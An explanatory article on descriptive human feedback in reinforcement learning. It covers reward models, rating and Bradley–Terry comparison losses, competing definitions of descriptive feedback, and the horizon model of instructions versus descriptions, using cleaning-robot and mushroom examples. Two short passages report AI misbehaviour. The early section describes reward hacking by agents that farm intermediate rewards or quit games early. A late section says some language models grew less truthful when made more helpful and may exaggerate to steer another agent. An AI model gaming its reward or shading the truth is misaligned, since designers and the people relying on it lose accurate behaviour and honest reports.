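# Descriptive human feedback in reinforcement learning: what it is, how it is encoded, and how it compares with ratings and comparisons

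## Reward models, ratings and comparisons

Descriptive human feedback is information from a person about which properties of an AI system's behaviour make that behaviour good or bad. People use it to train AI systems through reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect more of a numerical reward. Most training on human judgement uses simpler signals, either a rating of one piece of behaviour or a comparison that picks the better of two. A description adds the reason for the judgement. For a cleaning robot, "3 out of 10" is a rating, "the second route was better" is a comparison, and "you wet the carpet" is a description.

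### Agents and rewards

The agent is the program that learns. In each state, or situation, it takes an action that leads to a new state, and a reward function returns a number, the reward. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy. A trajectory is a sequence of states and actions, such as one complete cleaning run, and its return is the sum of the rewards along the way. (Many systems count later rewards slightly less than earlier ones, but the examples below do not.) *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of a thermostat. The state is the room temperature, the action is to switch the heater on or off, and the reward is 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of its target. One possible policy is "heater on below 70°F". Training changes the policy to increase its expected return.

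The thermostat's reward fits on one line because a thermometer measures everything that matters. Few household tasks can be measured so simply. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the examples of cleaning a table and scrambling an egg. The reward would have to be a function of the robot's sensor readings, and it is unclear how to write one that is high exactly when the egg is done well. A rough substitute can lead to reward hacking, in which the agent earns a high reward through behaviour its designers never wanted. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) cites agents that kept collecting intermediate rewards without reaching the goal, and others that quit a game early to avoid losing points. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor,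 2026) still describes reward design as a bottleneck. In practice, engineers often adjust the function by trial and error until the behaviour looks acceptable.

People can often recognise good behaviour that they could not define. Designers therefore collect human judgements and fit a function to them, called a reward model, which then scores behaviour in the person's place. They do this partly because an agent may need thousands of hours of experience, which is more than people can grade. In experiments by Christiano and colleagues, people gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment, and the reward model scored the rest.

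### Linear and neural reward models

The simplest reward model works on features, which are measurable properties of behaviour. It multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results:

R = w · features = w₁ × (feature 1) + w₂ × (feature 2) + …

Learning the reward then means finding the weights. In *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018) used seven features to capture how people like a car to drive, including its speed, its distance from other cars and its position in the lane.

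Suppose a cleaning robot's routes are described by only two features: how often the robot puts a wet mop on carpet and how many minutes it takes. Route A crosses the carpet once and takes 10 minutes. Route B avoids the carpet and takes 15. Someone who hates wet carpets and slightly dislikes waiting might have the weights −2 and −0.1. For that person, route A has a return of −2 × 1 − 0.1 × 10 = −3, and route B has a higher return of −0.1 × 15 = −1.5.

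A linear model is easy to read, but somebody has to choose its features beforehand, and it can't represent a preference about anything else. A neural reward model doesn't need a list of features. It takes the state and action as input and outputs a reward for that step, and the sum over the steps is the predicted return. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) used a six-layer network for simulated robots and driving. However, no single parameter in such a network represents "carpet", so it isn't clear which parameters to change in response to a remark about carpets.

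### Training on ratings

A rating gives the model a target number. Training adjusts the model to shrink the squared error, the square of the gap between the rating and the predicted return:

loss = (rating − predicted return)², averaged over all rated trajectories

Suppose the scale runs from −5 to 5, the person gives route A a −3, and the model currently predicts +1. The squared error is 16, and training adjusts the weights to reduce it. The weights −2 and −0.1 bring the error to zero, but so do 0 and −0.3, which belong to someone who does not mind a wet carpet and just wants the robot to finish. One rating cannot distinguish these two people, but a second rating of −1.5 for route B would, because only the first pair of weights fits both scores.

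That arithmetic requires people to use the scale exactly, but they don't. Biyik, Anari and Sadigh (2024) assume in *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* that people cannot reliably put a value on a robot's trajectory. One remedy is to use only the order of the grades. Kharyal and colleagues draw one trajectory from each grade, rank them by predicted return, and penalise the squared difference between rank and grade. If three trajectories have the grades 1, 2 and 0 and the model ranks them 0, 2 and 1, the loss is (1 + 0 + 1)/3, or two thirds. The model can give different returns to two trajectories both graded "good", whereas an earlier method pulled them towards the same value. On simulated robots, Kharyal and colleagues' method matched or beat the existing methods for ratings and for comparisons.

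### Training on comparisons

A comparison has no target number, so the model needs an assumption about how returns produce choices. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking things by pairwise contests. It gives every item a positive strength, and the probability that an item wins is its share of the two strengths combined. If the strength of a trajectory is e raised to the power of its return, the formula becomes

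P(B preferred to A) = e^R(B) / (e^R(A) + e^R(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(R(B) − R(A)))

If the two returns are equal, the probability is one half. As the gap grows, the probability that the person prefers the option with the higher return approaches 1. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' points predicts how often one will beat the other. For the cleaning robot, the gap is −1.5 − (−3) = 1.5, so the probability that the person prefers route B is 0.82.

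Training then minimises the cross-entropy loss, which for a clear choice is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that choice. If the person picks B, the loss is −ln 0.82, about 0.20. If they pick A, the loss is −ln 0.18, about 1.70, and the correction is much larger. Christiano and colleagues let people declare a tie, which counted as half a vote for each side, and left out pairs that people could not compare. They also assumed that one answer in ten was random, since people make mistakes even when the better option is obvious. Contractors watched clips of one to two seconds and took three to five seconds to answer. Between half an hour and five hours of this work was enough for most of the simulated robot tasks and Atari games tested.

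The same scheme trains language models, with the prompt as the state and the whole response as the action. The reward model gives each response a single score. People compare two responses to the same prompt, and training with the Bradley–Terry loss fits the reward model's scores to their choices. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model towards responses that score well.

According to Lambert, most preference training for language models uses Bradley–Terry reward models, and developers usually train on relative judgements and keep ratings as supplementary data. It is less clear whether comparisons are easier for people than ratings. Kaufmann and colleagues consider comparisons easier to give and less prone to bias, because the second option provides a fixed point of reference. Kharyal and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which people found rating less effortful and did better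 at the task. Both claims could be true if the hard part of rating is using the scale consistently over hundreds of judgements, which a short session barely tests.

The formula is an assumption about how people choose. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) worked out when the assumption holds and what happens when it fails. The formula cannot represent circular preferences, for instance, because no set of scores can put A above B, B above C and C above A. When people's choices break the assumption, training still returns the scores whose predicted choices come closest to the real ones on the pairs in the data. A low loss therefore doesn't prove that the person has a single consistent reward in mind.

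### What one comparison leaves open

The Bradley–Terry formula depends only on the difference between two returns. Adding 100 to both leaves the predicted preference unchanged, so even a perfectly consistent person's comparison cannot show whether either trajectory was good. Kharyal and colleagues make this a main argument for ratings, since a person comparing two bad trajectories can at best call them equal.

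A more damaging limitation is that a comparison doesn't show which feature led to the choice. In a linear model, as Biyik and colleagues show, a comparison provides information about the weights only through the difference between the two trajectories' features. Route B has one fewer carpet crossing than route A and takes five minutes longer. A second person is indifferent to carpets and likes the robot to clean for a long time, with weights of 0 and +0.3. The returns are then 3 for route A and 4.5 for route B, so the difference in return is again 1.5 and the probability of choosing B is again 0.82. For the first person, the avoided carpet crossing adds 2 to the difference and the extra minutes subtract 0.5, while for the second, the whole difference comes from the extra minutes. The answer "B" is equally good evidence for both sets of weights, and for any other pair of weights that gives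 a difference of 1.5.

The difference matters when the robot can choose other routes. Routes C and D both avoid the carpet, but C takes 10 minutes and D takes an hour.

| Route | Wet mop on carpet | Minutes | Return, weights (−2, −0.1) | Return, weights (0, +0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 10 | −3 | 3 |
| B | 0 | 15 | −1.5 | 4.5 |
| C | 0 | 10 | −1 | 3 |
| D | 0 | 60 | −6 | 18 |

The first reward favours route C, while the second favours route D and would favour an even longer route. The 2022 paper *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* states the general rule that ambiguity does no harm when all the rewards that fit the data lead to the same outcome. For example, a robot that only chose between routes A and B would be safe with either set of weights.

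Training doesn't favour the sensible reading either. If both weights start at zero and the model is trained only on the answer "B", each step changes the weights in proportion to the difference in features, so the minutes weight rises by 0.25 for every 0.05 that the carpet weight falls. The model mostly learns that long cleaning is good. If the designer had measured time in hours, the carpet weight would have changed more than the time weight, even with the same person giving the same answer.

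More comparisons can fix this if they are well chosen. Routes B and C differ only in time. The first person would choose C with probability 0.62 and the second with probability 0.18, so their answers about that pair begin to tell them apart. Biyik and colleagues automatically choose the pairs whose answers should most reduce uncertainty about the weights. But each answer carries at most one bit of information, and Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2025) observe in *Masked IRL* that learning a single reward function often takes thousands of answers. Demonstrations can be ambiguous too. In an example from the same paper, a robot arm carries a mug along a curved path, and the curve might mean "keep away from the laptop", "stay close to the person" or both.

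The same problem arises with language models, where there are far more features. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) notes that a Bradley–Terry model receives only the label, with no record of which qualities decided it. If the preferred responses in a dataset tend to be detailed or polite, the model may reward detail and politeness even where they are irrelevant. Partly for this reason, some newer reward models write a critique before giving a verdict.

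Taken as a complaint, the remark "you wet the carpet" means that the carpet weight is negative, which the comparison alone could not establish. This rules out the second person but leaves the size of the weight unknown. Weights of −0.5 and +0.2 also give a gap of 1.5, and they describe someone who minds the carpet a little and still enjoys a long clean. The remark and the comparison together narrow the possibilities further than either does alone. Basu and colleagues built their method on that combination, asking people which route they preferred and then which feature was most responsible.

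Telling the robot "go round the carpet" would be something else again. Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022), in *How to talk so AI will learn*, explain the distinction through mushroom picking. "Pick that one" is an instruction and supplies part of a policy, while "blue ones are bad" is a description and supplies part of the reward function. For the cleaning robot, the forms of feedback are:

- Rating: a number or grade for one trajectory, such as 3 out of 10 for route A.
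- Comparison: a judgement that one trajectory is better than another, such as B over A.
- Instruction or demonstration: what the agent should do or should have done, either in words ("go round the carpet") or as an example run.
- Description: a statement about which features make behaviour good or bad, such as "a wet mop on carpet is bad", though researchers draw the boundaries of this category differently.

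## What counts as descriptive feedback

"A wet mop on carpet is bad" is about as clear an example of descriptive feedback as a cleaning robot could receive. Similar remarks are harder to classify. "You wet the carpet" is about one cleaning run, "never take a wet mop over carpet" is a rule, and "this carpet takes a day to dry" is a fact that expresses no preference. Each of these three remarks counts as descriptive feedback under at least one published definition but not under another. The definitions differ partly because researchers wrote them for systems that accept different kinds of input.

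### From a single weight to any statement about the task

The strictest definition comes from the mathematical model of Sumers and colleagues, in which a description gives part of the reward function and an instruction gives part of a policy. A description pairs one feature with its exact weight, such as (blue, −2), so "Blue ones are bad" would not be exact enough. With six features and five possible values, a speaker has only 30 descriptions to choose from, and the listener discards every reward function that contradicts the description it hears. If an instruction names an action that isn't available, the listener chooses at random.

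*Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback* (Sumers, Ho and colleagues, 2020) had earlier used a looser test, based on what a remark refers to. Its example is a robot learning where its owner wants it to recharge. "Good job" refers to the trajectory the robot has just completed, and "You should have gone to the living room" refers to an action it could have taken. Only "I don't like seeing you in the kitchen" is descriptive, because it refers directly to features of the situation. A descriptive remark doesn't need to include a number, because the learner estimates how positive or negative the remark is and attaches that sentiment to the features. "I think Yellow is bad", a message from one of the paper's experiments, therefore counts as descriptive.

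They took these categories from research on teaching, where descriptive feedback is much broader and includes explanations and problem-solving strategies. They limited it to features because they wanted to recover a reward function. They note that in other settings a description might instead be about how actions change the world.

*RLHF-Blender* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2023) also defines descriptive feedback as a qualitative judgement about features, but its software accepts feedback that hardly looks like a judgement. Users can describe a desired goal state, even a partial one, such as a dry hall floor with the chairs back under the table. They can also brush over a region of an image to mark it as important. The brush stroke carries less information than "blue is bad", because it doesn't show whether the thing in that region is good or bad.

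In their later study of six feedback types, Metz and colleagues acknowledge that any declarative statement about the task could count as descriptive. This is the widest reading, and it would admit the carpet's drying time. They then adopt a narrow one for their experiments:

description: (features of states, features of actions) → a number

A description assigns a number to a set of features, and the number is a reward for everything that has those features. Under this definition, a description should not be about a single trajectory, which rules out "you wet the carpet". A descriptive preference takes two sets of features and records which is better, as in "a dry carpet matters more than a quick job". It is the relative version of a description, much as a comparison is the relative version of a rating.

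The most inclusive detailed scheme is in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, by Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024). They surveyed 141 papers and sorted human feedback along nine dimensions. They call descriptive feedback "a weakly defined term", place it at the level of features, and treat it as information that supplements other feedback. Their examples include rules, principles, constraints and subgoals. In one example, a person tells a household robot to always use a special cleaner on a certain type of wooden surface.

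Sumers and colleagues would have to call that remark an instruction, because it fixes an action for a set of situations. The disagreement has practical consequences, because a description allows trade-offs that a strict rule forbids. With the earlier person's weights of −2 for a carpet crossing and −0.1 for a minute, the 10-minute route A has a return of −3, and a 40-minute detour that avoids the carpet has a return of −4. A robot that has learned these weights will cross the carpet, because the crossing lowers the return by 2 and the extra half hour would lower it by 3. A robot that has learned "never take a wet mop over carpet" will take the detour, however long it is.

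When an agent has few options, descriptions and instructions can have the same effect. In the simulations of *Linguistic communication as (inverse) reward design* (2022), the agent had only three actions in each state, and descriptions were often equivalent to instructions. For example, if a robot can go through a carpeted hall or a tiled one, "carpet is bad" and "take the tiled hall" lead to the same choice. The description is more likely to be useful in another building, which probably has some carpet but may not have a tiled hall.

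### Form, intent and target

Much of the confusion about descriptive feedback comes from mixing up its form, intent and target. Form is how the person expresses the feedback, for instance in a sentence or with a tick-box. Intent is what the person is trying to do, such as evaluate, instruct or describe. Target is what the feedback is about, either one trajectory or a feature wherever it occurs.

The answers can combine in almost any way. "Good job" is a sentence, but it functions as a rating and contains no more information than a thumbs-up. A tick beside "noise" on a list of possible faults describes what was wrong, even though the user writes nothing. Kaufmann and colleagues report a more unusual combination called a feature trace. To teach a robot the feature "distance from a delicate object", a person demonstrates a movement during which that distance steadily grows or shrinks. The intent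 is descriptive, but the feedback is a single trajectory with no words. It doesn't indicate whether the distance should be large or small, so other feedback is needed to establish that.

Surveys often classify the intent of feedback by its form. Kaufmann and colleagues distinguish intent from form in principle but then label all natural language "descriptive", although they observe that people also use language to state preferences and suggest changes. *A Survey on Enhancing Reinforcement Learning in Complex Environments* (Rashidi Laleh and Nili Ahmadabadi, 2024) first divides human feedback into language and everything else, then treats description as one kind of language feedback, alongside instruction and abstraction. Such a scheme puts the spoken complaint "too noisy" and a tick beside "noise" in separate categories, even though a reward model could learn the same thing from both.

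Recent work on language-model agents relies even more on form. Tayal, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning*, include any natural-language feedback that an agent uses to improve, whether it comes from a person, a tool or the agent itself. They sort it by whether it takes effect while someone is defining the task, while the agent is revising an answer, or during training. This is useful for an engineer, but it doesn't show whether the feedback contained a reason. One of their examples of a training signal is "Response A is better than B because it addresses the edge case". This becomes a preference pair, which records the winner but not the reason, so the model trains on a comparison even though the person gave a description.

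Other work groups reasons with instructions. In *More Than a Score* (2026), a paper on recommendation systems, verbalized feedback includes both identifying errors and suggesting improvements. *OpenClaw-RL* (2026) trains agents on what happens after each of their actions, such as a user's reply or an error message. It uses an evaluative signal, which is a score of +1, 0 or −1, and a directive signal, which is a hint about what to change. The system extracts a hint only if the response contains a meaningful correction. "Thanks, looks good" has no directive content, while an error message that points to a particular line does. Reasons have no separate signal, so "You wet the carpet" would presumably lower the score and have a further effect only if the system could turn it into a hint.

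Intent and target are just as easy to merge. In the 2024 framework, Metz and colleagues make them separate dimensions, but when they classify established types of feedback, they put descriptive feedback at the level of features and nearly everything else at the level of instances. Several of their other dimensions help to show how varied descriptions can be:

- Observed or hypothetical: a description can be about something the robot did or about a situation that has not arisen. "You made the carpet wet" and "if you are carrying a mop, avoid the carpet" differ in this respect.
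- Absolute or relative: "I like blue pillows" judges one feature, and "I like blue pillows more than green ones" judges two.
- Explicit or implicit: Metz and colleagues count language as implicit, because software has to interpret it before it becomes a number. Kaufmann and colleagues count it as explicit, because the speaker means to give feedback.
- Alone or alongside other feedback: the framework treats descriptions as a supplement. In their 2025 experiments, however, Metz and colleagues trained some reward models on descriptions alone.

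The remaining dimensions (whether anyone asked for the feedback, how long a stretch of behaviour it covers and how many possible answers there are) don't separate descriptions from ratings or comparisons. But the framework has a useful category for remarks about the person giving the feedback, such as "My eyesight is bad, so I may confuse small objects." This remark should make a robot less confident in that person's judgements of small objects, even though it is neither praise nor complaint.

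### Is a critique of one response descriptive?

For language models, the difficult case is the critique, a written account of a response's strengths and faults. (Kaufmann and colleagues use "critique" differently, for a direct verdict that is often just "good" or "bad".) *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees* (Xu, Nie and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "the summary is mostly accurate, but it overlooks the main character's motivation". The critic names two features, accuracy and coverage of motivation, and finds fault with one. But the critic is discussing one summary, and has not said that every summary should discuss motivation.

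This critique is not descriptive under the narrow 2025 definition, because it gives the learner information about a single trajectory. It counts as descriptive under the 2024 framework, where a description can refer to aspects of behaviour that the person has observed.

The narrow view has a reasonable argument behind it, but excluding critiques creates a bigger problem than including them. The argument is that a learner can't tell from one critique how widely its reason applies. Motivation matters in a summary of a novel, may not matter in a two-line blurb, and has no place in a summary of a tax form. "A wet mop on carpet is bad" at least specifies which situations it covers. But if critiques were excluded, they would have to be classed as ratings, which don't include reasons. Critiques and general statements are also hard to tell apart in ordinary speech. "I don't like seeing you in the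 kitchen" sounds general, but the speaker says it after finding the robot in the kitchen once.

Critiques also contain material that isn't descriptive under either definition. Xu and colleagues compare four kinds of feedback for a learner that must reconstruct a hidden chain of reasoning steps. The table gives their measure of how hard the problem is, first in general and then for a chain of five steps with ten possibilities at each. The figures show how the difficulty scales and are not exact counts of attempts.

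| Feedback | What the learner finds out | Difficulty grows with | Ten options, five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | Whether the whole chain is right | options^steps | 100,000 |
| Explanation | Which step is the first wrong one | options × steps | 50 |
| Suggestion | What the first wrong step should have been | steps | 5 |
| Demonstration | The whole correct chain | constant | 1 |

With only a reward, the learner has to try whole chains of steps. Once it knows where the first mistake is, it can keep everything before that point and try the options for one step at a time, which takes far fewer attempts. But the "explanation" here gives only the mistake's position, as in "step three is wrong." Adding "because it divides by zero" would name what makes the step bad, and the learner could then look for the same fault in other problems. The result therefore supports telling a learner where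 it went wrong, but it doesn't measure how much a reason adds.

### A working definition

From here on, a description means a statement, in any form, about which features make behaviour good or bad. It may be about behaviour in general or about one trajectory, as long as it gives a reason that could apply to another trajectory. A critique is descriptive to the extent that it contains such reasons.

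This definition is wider than the 2025 one but leaves out several things that the 2024 framework includes. It excludes rules given without a reason and subgoals such as "fill the bucket first", because these are instructions. A desired result such as "the hall should be dry when you finish" is a description, because it specifies which property of the outcome is good and leaves the method to the robot. A feature that someone marks as important is incomplete by itself, but it becomes a description when it explains a judgement. If a person prefers route B to route A and marks "carpet" as the reason, the robot can infer that crossing the carpet counted against route A.

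It helps to record whether each description is general or about one run, because evidence about one kind may not apply to the other. For example, an experiment in which software assigns exact rewards to groups of features provides little evidence about how well a model learns from a paragraph of feedback on one essay.

To sort a remark:

1. Split it into separate claims and sort each one.
2. If a claim neither judges behaviour nor says what to do, treat it as background information.
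3. If it says what the robot should do or should have done, it is an instruction. A desired result that leaves the method open goes on to the next step.
4. If it presents a feature as good or bad, it is a description. If it ranks one feature above another, it is a descriptive preference.
5. If it gives a verdict without naming a feature, it is a rating when it covers one run and a comparison when it covers two.
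6. Mark each description as general or as being about one run.

The first step is needed because people mix these forms. In the experiment by Sumers and colleagues, human teachers guided human learners through a game of collecting coloured shapes. Evaluative feedback appeared in 63% of episodes, descriptive feedback in 34% and imperative feedback, their term for instructions, in 6%. The figures add up to more than 100% because teachers sometimes used more than one form in an episode.

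| Feedback to the cleaning robot | Type | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "Good job." | Rating | It praises the run and names no feature. |
| A tick beside "noise" on a list of faults | Description, one run | The list supplies the words, and the tick says which fault occurred. |
| "You wet the carpet." | Description, one run | As a complaint, it names a fault that could occur on any run. |
| "The second route was better because the carpet stayed dry." | Comparison and description, one run | The words after "because" are the description. |
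| "Go round the carpet. I hate it getting wet." | Instruction and general description | The second sentence would still help in a different room. |
| "Never take a wet mop over carpet." | Instruction | It covers many situations, but it fixes the action and gives no reason. |
| "Move farther from the stove." | Instruction, borderline | It names a feature, distance, but as something to change. |
| "A dry carpet matters more than a quick job." | Descriptive preference | It ranks two features and mentions no run. |
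| "This carpet takes a day to dry." | Background information | It is a fact about the carpet and judges nothing. |

Two of these depend on more than their wording. "You wet the carpet" is a complaint if the speaker minds, but someone who had asked the robot to shampoo the carpet could say it approvingly. A system that learns from such remarks therefore also needs the tone or the context.

*Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) gives "Move farther from the stove" as an example of comparative language, which expresses how one trajectory should differ from another. A robot could reasonably infer the description "more distance is better", but the speaker may have wanted only another half metre. If the robot treats the remark as a general preference for distance, it may never go near the stove.

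## When to ask for a description and when for an instruction

If a robot is about to make one movement while its owner watches, the instruction "move farther from the stove" may be all it needs. If it will work alone in other kitchens for a month, the description "being close to a hot stove is bad" will probably help it more. The 2022 model by Sumers and colleagues gives a formula for the value of a remark to a listener who will act on it a certain number of times, and predicts when a helpful person should switch from instructions to descriptions.

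### The horizon

The model has a speaker who knows how good or bad every feature is and a listener who doesn't. The speaker sees the listener's current situation, makes one remark and leaves. The listener then takes H actions, one in the situation the speaker saw and the rest in situations the speaker can't foresee. H is the horizon, and it measures how independently the listener will act. The speaker looks for the remark with the highest utility:

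utility = (1/H) × present value + (1 − 1/H) × future value

The present value is the reward the listener can expect from its next action after hearing the remark. The future value is the reward it can expect per later action, averaged over all the situations it might meet. Only one of the H actions is in the present, so the present value has a weight of 1/H and the future value has a weight of 1 − 1/H. The utility is therefore the expected reward per action. It equals the present value when H = 1 and depends almost entirely on the future value when H is very large.

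In an invented example, the owner of the cleaning robot can either tell it to take the left-hand route or explain that a wet mop on carpet is bad. The instruction is worth 2.0 now and 0.2 in later rooms. The description is worth 1.4 now, because the robot might still choose a poor route, and 0.8 in later rooms.

| Horizon | Instruction | Description |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 1.40 |
| 2 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
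| 4 | 0.65 | 0.95 |
| 10 | 0.38 | 0.86 |

At H = 4, the instruction is worth 0.25 × 2.0 + 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.65. In general, the two remarks tie when H = 1 + (the instruction's present advantage / the description's future advantage). Both advantages are 0.6 here, so they tie at H = 2. If the description's future advantage were only 0.1, because the other rooms had few carpets, they would tie at H = 7.

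The mushroom game shows why instructions lose value so quickly. Each mushroom's reward is the sum of the values of its colour and texture. Green is worth +2, red 0 and blue −2, while spotted is worth +1, solid 0 and striped −1. There are nine kinds of mushroom and each patch contains three, so each kind appears in only a third of patches. A listener told to "take the spotted red one" has to choose at random in the rest. On later patches, an instruction is therefore worth on average a quarter of the mushroom's value, or 0.25 for spotted red. The description "green is +2" is worth about 1.28 on later patches, compared with 1.75 for a listener who knows all the feature values.

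In simulations, a nearly perfect speaker therefore talked about different things as the horizon (H) grew. For one patch with no green mushrooms, the speaker first steered the listener to the spotted red one, then warned about blue, and finally described green, which was irrelevant to that patch. According to *Linguistic communication as (inverse) reward design*, simulated speakers who could use descriptions used nothing else once H was above 2. The point at which speakers switch depends on the number of options, though. With five or more mushrooms in a patch, one feature often isn't enough to single out the best, and instructions become a better choice at short horizons.

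### Working out the horizon from the remark

The listener so far has been literal, giving words a fixed meaning. A pragmatic listener also considers why the speaker chose those words. If Alice says she ate some of the cookies, Bob concludes that some are left, because otherwise she would have said "all".

In the mushroom game, the pragmatic listener goes through every possible set of feature values and every possible horizon. For each combination it calculates how likely a helpful speaker would have been to make the remark, then adds up the results across horizons:

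P(rewards given remark) ∝ sum over H of P(remark given rewards and H) × P(H) × P(rewards)

The chance that a speaker makes a particular remark grows with e^(β × utility), so higher-utility remarks are more likely but not certain. The Bradley–Terry formula has the same form. β measures how reliably the speaker picks the best remark, and a value of 3 fitted the human data best.

The invented case shows how the owner's choice of remark gives evidence about the owner's horizon. Suppose the owner can choose only between those two remarks, the rewards are as above, and the robot initially assigns equal probability to H = 1 and H = 4. With β = 3, an owner with a horizon of 1 would choose the instruction with probability 0.86, and an owner with a horizon of 4 with probability 0.29. The probability of H = 1 therefore rises from 0.50 to 0.75 if the robot hears the instruction and falls to 0.17 if it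 hears the description.

The horizon affects what the listener should conclude about the rewards. If H is 1, "take the spotted red one" shows only that this mushroom beats the two beside it. If H is 4, the speaker probably thinks spotted red mushrooms are worth taking in other patches too. A listener who wrongly assumes a long horizon will mistake a local correction for a general preference, as in the stove example, while one who wrongly assumes a short horizon will learn too little. A listener who infers the horizon and the rewards together doesn't have to assume a horizon in advance.

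### The mushroom experiment

To test the model on people, Sumers and colleagues recruited 119 online participants to play a mushroom guide. The guide accompanied each tourist to one patch, and the tourist then visited zero, one or three more alone, for a horizon of 1, 2 or 4 patches. Participants first learned the value of every feature, then advised 28 tourists each. They chose either an instruction or a description from drop-down menus and never found out what the tourist picked. The 99 participants who passed comprehension and attention checks produced 2,772 utterances, of which 1,203 were instructions and 1,569 were descriptions.

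People preferred instructions at H = 1 and descriptions at longer horizons. Most of the change came between H = 1 and H = 2, and the shift between 2 and 4 only just reached statistical significance. People also switched less completely than the simulated speakers did. Even if every remark at H = 1 was an instruction, people must have given more than 250 instructions to tourists who were going on alone.

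The researchers then gave the 2,772 utterances to different listeners and measured how well each would choose on future patches. In a second test, each listener started from the utterance and learned by trial and error for 25 choices. Regret is the total reward a listener missed by not always taking the best mushroom, so lower is better.

| Listener | Future reward per choice | Regret after 25 choices |
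|---|---|---|
| No remark, trial and error only | – | 12.14 |
| Literal | 0.79 | 10.23 |
| Pragmatic, assumes H = 1 | 0.83 | 9.76 |
| Pragmatic, assumes H = 4 | 0.91 | 9.67 |
| Pragmatic, told the true H | 0.93 | 9.42 |
| Pragmatic, infers H | 0.94 | 9.55 |

Choosing at random earns 0 on average, and the best listener earned a little over half the maximum of 1.75 after a single remark. Most of the reduction in regret came from having a remark at all. Taking it literally reduced regret by 1.91, and inferring the horizon reduced it by a further 0.68.

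The listener that inferred the horizon H did slightly better on future reward than the one that was given it, probably because people didn't follow the theory exactly even when the researchers had set the horizon for them. It did slightly worse on regret. Both differences are small, so a designer who can ask about the horizon has little reason to infer it.

The averages also don't show how differently pragmatic reasoning affected the two kinds of remark. It raised the future reward from instructions by 0.42 and lowered the reward from descriptions by 0.07. It helped with instructions because it let the listener treat an order about one mushroom as evidence about features. A literal listener told to "take solid green mushrooms" keeps taking them even when the same patch has a spotted green one that it has good reason to think is worth more. This matters because 57% of the instructions named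 a mushroom that wasn't the best in the game.

### People don't exaggerate as much as they should

The loss on descriptions occurs because the model wrongly predicts how people speak. It assumes that speakers choose descriptions only to maximize the listener's reward, whether or not the descriptions are true. Suppose one mushroom in a patch is spotted. The true description "spotted is +1" leads the simulated literal listener to take it 91% of the time. The false "spotted is +2" raises this to 99.5%, because the listener chooses more consistently when it believes the difference in value is larger. *Extending rational models of communication from beliefs to actions* (2021), which introduced the task, simulated speakers of this kind and found that they told the truth only 44% of the time.

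Real participants nearly always chose the true description, even when an exaggeration would have helped more. The pragmatic listener was designed to allow for exaggeration and other strategic choices, so it treated "+1" as compatible with +2 and lost accurate information. Based on the experiment's figures, a listener that interpreted descriptions literally and only instructions pragmatically would have averaged about 0.97, better than any of the listeners tested.

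*Reconciling Truthfulness and Relevance as Epistemic and Decision-Theoretic Utility* (Sumers, Ho and colleagues, 2023) reports two later experiments in which speakers cared about both truth and usefulness. When the two conflicted, speakers gave up some of one for more of the other, rather than always putting truth first.

Language models can also give up truthfulness to be more helpful. Liu, Sumers and colleagues (2024) put seven of them in the guide's role in *How do Large Language Models Navigate Conflicts between Honesty and Helpfulness?* Asking the models to reason step by step made most of them more helpful but less truthful, although GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo were always truthful. Those models are now old, but a language model that writes descriptions for another agent may still exaggerate a feature's importance to get that agent to choose the right action.

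### What the menus left out

The experiment shows that people can use the horizon to choose between instructions and descriptions when someone has explained why it matters. The menu buttons read "Instruct Them" and "Teach Them", and the training explained that teaching gives general information and that tourists choose at random if they can't find the named mushroom. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether people would consider the horizon unprompted.

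The utility also leaves out the effort of composing a remark, and the researchers cut the number of possible descriptions from 30 to 16 so that choosing one wouldn't be much more work than choosing among nine instructions. Someone writing their own feedback may well find "go left" easier to write than a description, whatever the horizon.

The other big simplification is that speaker and listener agreed on what every word meant. Experiments on teaching by words and by demonstration show how much this agreement matters. In *Show or Tell?*, Sumers, Ho and Griffiths (2020) paired 164 teachers and learners in a game of collecting coloured shapes. Teachers either sent free-form chat messages or replayed the level while the learner watched. Some teachers saw the same shapes and colours as the learner, while others saw only how many points each object was worth.

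| Teaching method | Teacher sees shapes and colours | Teacher sees only points |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 100 | 59 |
| Demonstration | 98 | 105 |

Learners without any teacher also averaged 59, so chat from teachers who couldn't see the features gave almost no benefit. These teachers resorted to remarks such as "top left corner is the best", which help little once the objects move. Demonstrations were no less effective, since a teacher can collect the right objects without knowing what they look like to the learner.

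Teaching in words worked clearly better than demonstration when the rule was complicated and both teacher and learner could see the features. In a study also called *Show or tell?*, Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2023) taught 208 learners rules of three levels of complexity. Learners taught by chat understood the rules better than those who watched demonstrations, and the gap widened as the rules became more complex. Those who watched demonstrations tended to settle on a rule that was too simple. In a second experiment with 284 pairs, the teacher again could not see the features, and chat again became less effective while demonstration remained effective. Teachers found even difficult rules easy to demonstrate, but learners found it hard to work out what the examples meant.

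*Characterizing tradeoffs between teaching via language and demonstrations in multi-agent systems* (Yu, Goodman and Mu, 2023) found a similar pattern in neural networks that had to invent their own language. Demonstration worked better in the simplest version of the task, with three colours and three shapes, and language worked better in the harder versions. So the advantage of language doesn't depend entirely on the rich vocabulary people already share.

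None of these studies compares descriptions with instructions directly, since a chat message can be either. But the successful chat teachers mostly talked about shapes and colours, and the unsuccessful ones mostly pointed to particular objects. That fits the horizon model if we add that a description has to use features the listener can recognise.

### Free advice in longer tasks

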